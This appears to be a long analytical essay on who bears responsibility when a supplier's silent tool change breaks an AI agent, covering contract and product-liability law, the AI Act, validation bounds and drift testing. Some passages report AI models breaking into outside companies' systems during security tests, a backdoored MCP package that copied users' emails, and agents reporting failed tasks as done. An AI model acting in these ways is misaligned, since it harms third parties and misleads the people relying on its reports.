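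Alert counts would be harder to interpret if an agent generated the alerts. A rule gives the same output whenever it reads the same data, so a sudden drop in alerts means that the rule, its input or the patients have changed. An agent's tool calls also vary by chance, so a drop would be weaker evidence of such a change. A hospital could instead monitor what each tool returns, such as the share of results that are empty or lack units. This would reveal if a tool suddenly returned no antiplatelet drugs for any patient, regardless of how the agent used the result.

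Test patients with known correct answers would also work for agents, but they have to be up to date. A test patient who started amiodarone before November 2009 would have kept code 40, and the broken alert would have passed the test. The hospital would have needed a test patient entered after the change to find the fault.

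## Who answers when a supplier's update makes an agent fail?

Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a software company, the agent builder. The builder uses another company's model and connects it to the order company's `get_order` tool. The order company then starts reporting amounts in cents without telling anyone. The model and its instructions stay the same.

By Monday the agent had handled 3,000 requests. In 60 of them the customer had paid €2.00 or less (€1.50 on average), so the number the agent read was within its limit of 200, and it paid a hundred times too much. The shop overpaid 60 × (€150.00 − €1.50) = €8,910. The agent also passed staff 2,800 cases that it would normally have settled alone. At six minutes each and €30 an hour, the staff time cost another €8,400, for a total loss of €17,310.

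| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order company | That the unit had changed, but not what its customers used the number for | The change, its date and any notice | Amounts in euros, according to its documentation; its terms also allowed changes at any time |
| Agent builder | That each refund depended on one number from outside | The choice of tool, the instructions and any check on the number | An agent that refunds the amount paid |
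| Shop | What each customer had really paid | The limit of €200, and whether to compare refunds with its own records | A correct refund for its customers |
| Model developer | Nothing about the order company | The model's weights | A fixed version of the model |

The model developer kept its promise. It never promised that the model would notice an odd amount, and Kraishan's trials showed that agents often miss wrong values. Each of the other three alone could have prevented most or all of the loss. The order company could have given notice, the builder could have tested the tool daily with an order of known value, and the shop could have checked payments against its records. The payment company could also have refused any refund larger than the original payment.

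If customers had instead received too little, the shop would still owe them the rest, whichever company caused the mistake. The dispute between the companies is harder to resolve.

### Contract and negligence in the United States

The shop has lost only money, so under US law a contract claim is usually its best route. The shop would normally sue the builder, which would then try to recover from the order company. Terms for online services commonly offer the service "as is", let the supplier change it, exclude indirect losses and cap liability at the fees paid over some period. US courts generally enforce such limits between businesses. If the order company charges the builder €50 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, it would owe at most €600. The builder could owe the shop far more, depending on the contract between them.

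A promise to announce "breaking changes" may not help either. The order company could argue that nothing broke, since `amount` is still a number and old calls still work. A clause that covers this case would have to mention units, defaults and side effects. The builder could also rely on the documentation, because a specific description of a product can count as a warranty. But that rule is clearest for sales of goods, and courts differ on whether hosted software counts as goods.

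Negligence law requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage that the breach caused. One well-known test for a breach, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution *B* with the probability *P* and size *L* of the loss it would prevent. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the chance of such a switch is 5% a year and checking refunds against payment records costs the shop €300 a year. The expected loss is 0.05 × €17,310 ≈ €866, which is more than the checks cost, so the shop was careless. If the order company has 100 similar customers and an unannounced switch has a 10% chance of harming each, the expected harm to them is €173,100, far more than the cost of emailing them a warning. Both companies were careless, and the formula doesn't divide the loss between them. Most states let a jury compare the parties' fault,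 but many also bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, especially between companies that could have dealt with the risk in a contract, so this claim might fail before anyone compares fault.

Strict product liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but it has a similar limit because it mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. Courts also disagree about when software is a product. No reported US judgment seems to address an agent that failed because a supplier changed a tool without notice.

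### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU is extending strict liability to software through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. Software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so they apply to a product first sold on 9 December. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original wording, which was "after 9 December" before a correction.

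Under the Directive, a digital service counts as a component if a product can't perform one of its functions without the service. One of the Directive's examples is live traffic data for a navigation system, which resembles the order data the refund agent needs. But information as such, including the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. A court might therefore have to decide whether a wrong amount is a faulty service or just wrong information.

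Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from a connected service or software update within their control. A third party's component counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it or presents it as part of the product, but not if the manufacturer only made the connection possible or recommended a brand. A builder that sells its agent with `get_order` included would therefore probably be liable if a later change to that tool made the agent defective, while a builder that only lets customers connect any MCP server probably would not, at least on this ground.

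That builder could still face a claim that the agent itself is defective. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the agent. Tools change so often that a builder would find it hard to argue that a change was unforeseeable.

The maker of a faulty component can also be liable, unless it proves that the fault lies in the design of the larger product. The order company might argue that no agent should pay out money based on one unchecked number. If both companies are liable, an injured person can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. However, a micro or small software company can agree with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer won't seek a contribution from it. Free and open-source software developed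 or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable for defects in it.

None of this would help the shop, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of private data. Purely financial loss is excluded, so neither the shop's overpayments nor a customer's missing refund would qualify.

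Suppose a household agent controls the heating using temperature readings from an outside service, and the service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a cold night the house is at 5°C, so the service reports 41. The agent takes this as Celsius, concludes that the house is far too hot and turns the heating off. If the pipes freeze and burst, the owner could claim for the damage to the house.

No court has yet ruled on such a case under the new rules. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules even if a tool they use changes later, unless the change is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other threshold, this means an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that also creates or increases a hazard. It is unclear whether a supplier's switch of units would ever qualify. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October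 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too, but Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the proposal is not yet law.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies prepare for such failures, but it does not set rules on who pays for them. Under the current text of *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, the provider of a high-risk AI system and any supplier of its tools, services or components must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

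An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the order company would not need such an agreement. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk. If its supplier of income data switched from yearly to monthly figures, the agent could treat applicants as earning a twelfth of their actual income. Article 25 doesn't expressly require the supplier to give notice of such a change, but the provider would have good reason to require it in the agreement, since it could hardly keep its system accurate without notice.

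The agreement may also be with the wrong company. The think tank CERRE notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act. Most official MCP servers, for example, pass calls on to another service, so the company that signs the agreement may learn of a change no sooner than its customer does.

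The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale (Article 72) and to report serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73), normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths and serious damage to health or property, so a few wrong refunds would not normally count. Companies that use high-risk systems must monitor them too, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months (Article 26).

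Most of these rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

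### A fake email tool

In September 2025, `postmark-mcp`, a software package on npm, began copying its users' emails to an outsider. It appeared to come from Postmark, a company that sends emails for other businesses. According to Postmark, an impersonator first published 15 versions to win users' trust. The next one, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor that sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside address. Postmark had no part in the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

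ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package built up trust through 15 harmless versions in only two days. OSV's public vulnerability record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16, so a user who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided this backdoor.

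The person who made the change is clearly to blame, but that is little help to users who can't identify the person behind the account name. Postmark did not supply the package, so a claim against it would be weak. The company that installed the package would probably have to answer to its own customers for the leaked emails. The new EU Directive would not cover the leak itself, because it treats data leaks separately from data loss.

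### Meta's misconfigured test

A case from August 2026 involved a faulty test environment rather than an update. Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company that ran the test. The misconfiguration had given the model internet access, and the model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service.

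Irregular confirmed the incident and said it involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the models broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic accepted part of the blame, attributing the problem to "a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". Another of Irregular's customers blamed Irregular. Neither statement is a legal finding, and Meta had promised a full account after its investigation.

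In this case, as in the refund example, a partner controlled the environment and the model acted on a false picture of it. Meta and Irregular can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but the company whose systems the model entered had presumably agreed to nothing and would have to rely on other law.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

One proposal is that the company using the agent should answer because it chose the tool. This gives customers one obvious company to turn to. It also puts the cost on the company that knows how much money is at stake, since the order company can't tell whether a client uses `amount` for refunds or for a monthly chart. The main objection is that the shop can't see or stop a change on a remote server. If the shop always pays, the order company has little reason even to send an email that could prevent the loss.

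Another proposal is that suppliers should answer for changes they don't announce, because they know about a change first and can easily warn everyone. But almost any correction can disrupt somebody's agent, and the possible losses are unrelated to the supplier's fee. A supplier that charges €50 for a service and faces claims for thousands may announce every trivial edit, delay security fixes or stop serving agents. Also, a notice protects the shop only if someone acts on it, and telling the agents about an update hardly helped in the study by Xu and colleagues.

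The third option is to share liability according to control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses control, foreseeability and benefit, among other principles, to allocate duties under the Act. Its list of actors covers model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but not tool suppliers. Under these principles, the order company in the refund example would bear a large share of the liability because it controlled the change, and the builder and the shop would bear smaller shares because they could have foreseen it.

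This approach is hard to apply when more than one party could have prevented the loss. Here, the loss would have been avoided if the order company had warned its customers and they had acted on the warning, or if the builder had run its test. Each party can therefore seem fully responsible, and the facts don't determine a split such as 60 to 40. Arguing over the percentages could easily cost more than the €17,310 that was lost.

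Sharing still seems the best of the three, provided that injured people don't have to wait for the companies to agree. Under the EU Directive, victims of the harm it covers can already recover everything from one company, and the companies settle the shares later. For financial losses, a contract can fix the shares in advance. The order company could accept liability up to a realistic amount for any unannounced change of meaning, and the shop could accept the loss from any payment it failed to check against its own records.

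### The records that prove a cause

Whichever rule applies, someone has to show what changed and that the change caused the loss. The shop and the builder would need most of the following records.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Raw results of every tool call, with times | `get_order` returned 45.00 for an order on Friday and 4500 for the same order on Monday |
| Complete tool definitions, as the model received them | Whether the supplier had announced the new unit in the text |
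| Model version, instructions and settings | The agent itself had not changed |
| The supplier's release log and notices | Who changed the service, when, and whom they told |
| Payments made and amounts originally paid | The size of the loss |

In this example, the first record would be nearly enough, because the same order can't have cost two different amounts. If the update only lowers the success rate, the parties would also need repeated runs with the old and new tools to rule out chance. Saved runs can also reveal failures nobody had noticed. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

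The supplier's release log is the hardest to get. Under the EU Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, although the defendant can rebut this. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that are not parties to the case. These third parties may withhold trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective. The shop could not use either rule for its financial loss, so it would do better to get access to the supplier's logs written into the contract.

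Companies may also delete their own records too soon. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A builder that deletes its logs after six months might be unable to show that a supplier's change, rather than its own agent, caused the harm.

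## Can validating an agent set limits on its environment?

Suppose the refund agent passed every test before release. That result holds for the validated conditions, meaning the tool versions, data and services the builder tested it with. To predict how the agent will do for customers, the builder must also show that it will stay within those conditions in use. No test of the agent can show this, because the order company can change `get_order` no matter how well the agent scored.

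Validation shows that an agent works in a particular environment, but it doesn't keep the agent there. The operator has to do that separately, or at least notice when the environment has changed.

### A limit on the failure rate

A failure in use happens either within the validated conditions or outside them. Suppose a monitor looks for changed dependencies and stops some of the affected runs. If the operator counts a stopped run as a delay and not as a failure, then

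$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure} \mid \text{within}) + P(\text{outside and undetected})$$

The last term assumes the worst, which is that every undetected run outside the validated conditions fails. With invented numbers, the agent fails in 2% of runs within the conditions, 10% of runs meet a changed dependency, and the monitor stops 80% of those:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 0.02 + 0.10 \times (1 - 0.80) = 0.04$$

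Without the monitor, the limit would be 12%. The 4% is a share of all runs, including the 8% that the monitor stops. Among the runs that go ahead, up to 4.1% could fail.

| Term | Invented value | What the operator can measure | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate within the conditions | 2% | Results of repeated runs with the tested tools | Whether the test tasks resemble customers' requests |
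| Share of runs that meet a changed dependency | 10% | Known past changes | Past changes that nobody noticed, and all future ones |
| Share of those runs that the monitor stops | 80% | Alarms when the operator changes a test copy of a tool | Alarms for changes that nobody thought to try |

Even the first term is uncertain. Six failures in 300 independent runs give a failure rate of 2%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is nearly 4%. Using that figure instead would raise the overall limit to almost 6%.

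The other two terms are harder to estimate, and errors in them tend to occur together because a change that the monitor misses is probably also missing from the operator's list of past changes. The operator then underestimates how often tools change and overestimates how many changes the monitor catches. If 20% of runs actually encounter a changed dependency and the monitor stops only half of them, the limit is 12% instead of 4%.

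The limit is also an average over time, while a remote tool usually changes for every run at once. If 10% of a year's runs meet a changed dependency, they could be all the runs on about 36 days. If a monitor misses the changes on a fifth of those days, every refund could be wrong for a week, even though the yearly average would stay within 4%.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage networks and IT systems, cautions that its equations are not evidence that any deployment satisfies a bound. The same applies to the inequality here. It is always true, but its result is only a guess if the operator's inputs are guesses.

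### Three ways to stay within the conditions

The operator can freeze the environment by pinning software versions and replacing live services with copies, which prevents any change in the parts the operator runs. But a refund agent with a frozen copy of the order system couldn't refund anything bought after the copy was made. Freezing everything suits an agent that analyzes a finished dataset much better than one that needs current information.

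A second strategy is to restrict the agent to approved tools and data. This keeps out unknown servers and the open web, and reduces the number of dependencies that can change. If each tool has an independent 1% chance of having changed before a run, the chance that at least one has changed is 9.6% with ten tools and 3.9% with four. However, an approved tool can still change after approval, and the agent can no longer handle requests that need other tools or data.

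The operator can also let the environment change, detect when it no longer matches the validated conditions, and hand the affected cases to a person. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, the monitor in the example correctly stops 80 of the 100 affected cases. If it also stops 3% of the 900 unaffected cases, or 27, staff receive 107 cases a day, which is nearly 11 hours of work at six minutes each.

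| What moves | Fix the environment | Approved tools and data only | Detect and hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | For software the operator runs | No | Yes |
| Structure of the schema | For software the operator runs | No, if approval depends only on the tool's name | Yes, but for results only if the monitor checks them |
| Wording of the description | For software the operator runs | Same as for the schema | Yes, if the monitor compares the full text |
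| Meaning of a value | For software and data the operator runs | No | Only with a known correct value or a second source |
| Returned content | Only in a frozen copy | Keeps out unapproved sources, but not changes in approved ones | Only in part |
| Side effects | For software the operator runs | Only by banning the risky tool altogether | Only if the monitor checks the outcome |
| Main cost | Old data and missed security fixes | Tasks that need other tools | Staff time and delays |

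For high-stakes uses, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that agents ask for clarification or abstain instead of making a confident error. This requires the agent to recognize its own uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring this ability by pairing each successful task with each failed one and counting how often the agent was more confident about the success. But after a silent change, an agent may have no reason to be less confident. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents with out-of-date experience almost always reported failed tasks as done. A separate monitor is therefore safer than relying on the agent to doubt itself.

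The person who takes over must also be able to see what went wrong. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer whose AI tool rated the risk of departures from normal procedure. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of ratings across sites, it found that none of the cases at one site had been rated high-risk, although some should have been.

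The tool had been trained on a factory for sterile products, but this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when they were missing. The manufacturer now requires an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how a reviewer can approve every case and miss the pattern. In the refund example, staff who see only the output of `get_order` would see the same wrong number as the agent. They need the shop's own payment records to catch the error.

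### Contracts between tools and agents

Engineers can write a conditional claim as an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts of this kind for language-model agents. Because agents behave partly at random, the guarantee Γ holds only with some probability *p* when the assumption *A* is true:

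$$P(\Gamma \mid A) \ge p$$

For the refund agent, *A* could be that `get_order` returns the amount paid, in euros. Γ could be that the agent refunds this amount or passes the case to staff, with *p* = 0.98.

Several contracts can form a chain if each guarantee supplies the next assumption. In Bensalem and colleagues' example, a caregiver tells a service robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer of checks compares the robot's plan with the instructions and rules. The second examines the current situation and blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is taking place. The third supervises the robot's movements. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, a standard result gives a lower limit for all three together:

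$$P(\text{all three}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

If each layer is 98% reliable, the limit is 94%. If each is 60% reliable, the limit is negative and therefore uninformative, so the method is useful only when the layers are already reliable.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Their position paper sketches a design and lists the effect of drift on such contracts as an open problem.

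A contract is most useful when a program can check its assumption. A program cannot tell from the value of `amount` alone whether the unit is euros, because 180 could represent a €180 order before the order company switched to cents or a €1.80 order afterward. After the switch, the assumption is false and the contract no longer guarantees anything.

The robot can detect a dark corridor with separate sensors, but a software agent often learns about its environment only through the tools that may have changed. To check the unit, the operator needs another source, such as a test order with a known price.

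Contracts fail to cover open web content for a different reason. An operator can write the assumption that no page contains false or misleading text, but no program can verify it, and the pages' owners have not agreed to it. A narrower assumption, such as a list of approved sites, is easy to check but gives little assurance about what those sites will publish later.

Some guarantees don't depend on what a tool or page returns. If the payment company refuses any refund larger than the original payment, the agent can't refund €180 on a €1.80 order, whatever `get_order` returns. The operator then relies on the payment company's records, which are a smaller and more stable dependency than the whole web. The rule limits the damage, but the agent may still fail to complete the refund.

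### Operating conditions in driving and medicine manufacturing

Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Bensalem and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Following existing practice, their version covers the physical surroundings, the available sensors and the context, such as the time of day. They add rules on authorization and social limits such as privacy.

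Outside this domain, the earlier guarantees no longer hold, even if the agent can still perform the action. The agent must then drop part of its plan or hand over to a person. Within the domain, the operator can also adjust the agent's autonomy, its permitted tools and the number of steps it may take before a check. For example, when the definition of `get_order` changes, the refund agent could keep looking up orders but need approval for each payment until someone has tested the new version.

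None of the five categories explicitly includes tool versions, units or data sources, so an operator concerned about dependency drift would have to add them.

The description of the domain must also be specific. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, compares two evaluations both meant to show how well household agents generalize. One could test handling objects and the other moving around a home. "Refunds for online shops" would be similarly vague without the currency, the tool versions and the range of return terms.

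*Annex 22*, a draft from a joint consultation by the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), sets out European Union rules on validated conditions for AI in medicine manufacturing. It covers critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft addresses both the test result and the conditions in use.

Before testing, the manufacturer must describe the model's inputs, including all common and rare variations, and the test data must represent them. Before the model goes into use, the manufacturer must place the model, its computer system and the surrounding process under change control. After any change to these, including a change to physical objects that the model uses as input, the manufacturer must assess whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to. The manufacturer must also monitor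 whether the inputs are still within the described range, and should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

The draft allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). A locked language model is static but usually not deterministic. The draft also says explicitly that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). In non-critical applications, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

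This exclusion may change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports in *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, and that the agency is still considering the question. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. EMA at first expected a final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027, and the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

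The workshop, held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, asked experts whether guardrails could make such models acceptable, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. It also asked how manufacturers can keep track of changes in AI services that suppliers run in the cloud. Change control for an agent is weakest here, because a manufacturer can't assess an update it doesn't know about.

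Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that dropping the ban would make little difference because language models fit the draft's other requirements badly. For example, manufacturers must show that the test data played no part in training, but they don't know what data a language model's developer trained it on.

### Testing an agent on many changes

The opposing view is that operators should test how well an agent adapts to changes instead of trying to limit the environment. There is a good case for this, since tools change too often to revalidate an agent after every edit, and a strict monitor would stop many runs that the agent could have handled. Training on varied tool names or page designs also made agents more robust in the studies by Lv and colleagues and by Ishmam and Marino.

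Qian and colleagues proposed a way to test this for personal agents in July 2026. Evaluators would apply the same planned change to agents with different user histories and compare the results. A test must change one part of the agent's situation at a known time, keep the agent's memory and other stored state across the change, measure the effects on other parts, and repeat the change for different users. None of the 15 public benchmarks they examined met all four conditions.

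In one proposed test, a reporting agent uses a statistics service that starts to require an extra argument, `method="pearson"`. A light user's agent has no stored routines, while a power user's agent remembers the old call and has a saved routine for writing reports. The proposal includes five measures.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Adaptation latency | How soon after the change the agent starts to succeed consistently |
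| Graceful degradation | How often a failing agent admits the problem, avoids unsupported claims and suggests a next step |
| Safety and privacy | Whether the agent still follows the rules after adapting |
| Coherence | Whether parts of the agent's work unrelated to the change still function |
| Regression rate | The share of this user's previously solved tasks that now fail |

Suppose consistent success means three correct results in a row. An agent that fails, succeeds, fails and then succeeds three times has an adaptation latency of 4, because the run of successes starts with the fourth task. The regression rate can depend on the user. If the change breaks 1 of the light user's 20 tasks and 9 of the power user's 20, the combined rate of 25% is far from their individual rates of 5% and 45%.

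The event in the example also tightens the rules on storing data, so a failure could come from either change. This conflicts with the condition that a test should change one part at a time. Testing each change separately would solve this. It is still unknown how well the measures work in practice.

A test on sampled changes can support a claim about similar changes. If evaluators randomly sampled 59 of the changes an agent will meet and it handled them all, they could be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 5% (0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05). But nobody can sample future changes, so evaluators choose from the ones they know, such as those in bug reports. Zhu and colleagues, cited in the proposal, found that misuse of APIs and incompatible APIs accounted for 55% of 998 bug reports on agent software. Such reports probably include few silent changes of meaning, because people report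 what they notice. An attacker could also choose a change that the tests left out.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. If each of ten tools can change in six ways, there are 60 single changes and 1,770 pairs. Testing each pair with five user histories would take 8,850 tests. Qian and colleagues concede that testing every combination is infeasible and suggest focusing on risky links, such as those between memories and tools. They also note that an agent can become unsafe after an update by learning a new skill or storing sensitive information, so evaluators would have to repeat the safety tests.

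Testing an agent's adaptability therefore widens its validated conditions, but only to include the changes tested. Safety-critical industries work the same way. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation rules that require sensors to be tested at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration, but these tests also provide evidence only for the conditions tested.

Widening the conditions can still help. Suppose the refund agent's builder tests it on changes that account for half of the affected runs, or 5% of all runs, and the agent fails in 6% of those runs. The failure rate within the wider conditions is then about 2.2%. If the monitor still catches 80% of the remaining changes, 1% of all runs are outside the conditions and undetected, so the overall limit falls from 4% to 3.2%. The monitor also stops only 4% of runs instead of 8%.

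However, the changes easiest to think of may also be the easiest to detect. Suppose the monitor's original 80% came from catching all the changes now tested and 60% of the others. The undetected share would then stay at 2% of runs, and the limit would be 4.2%. The shop would hand fewer cases to staff but be no better protected against unforeseen changes.
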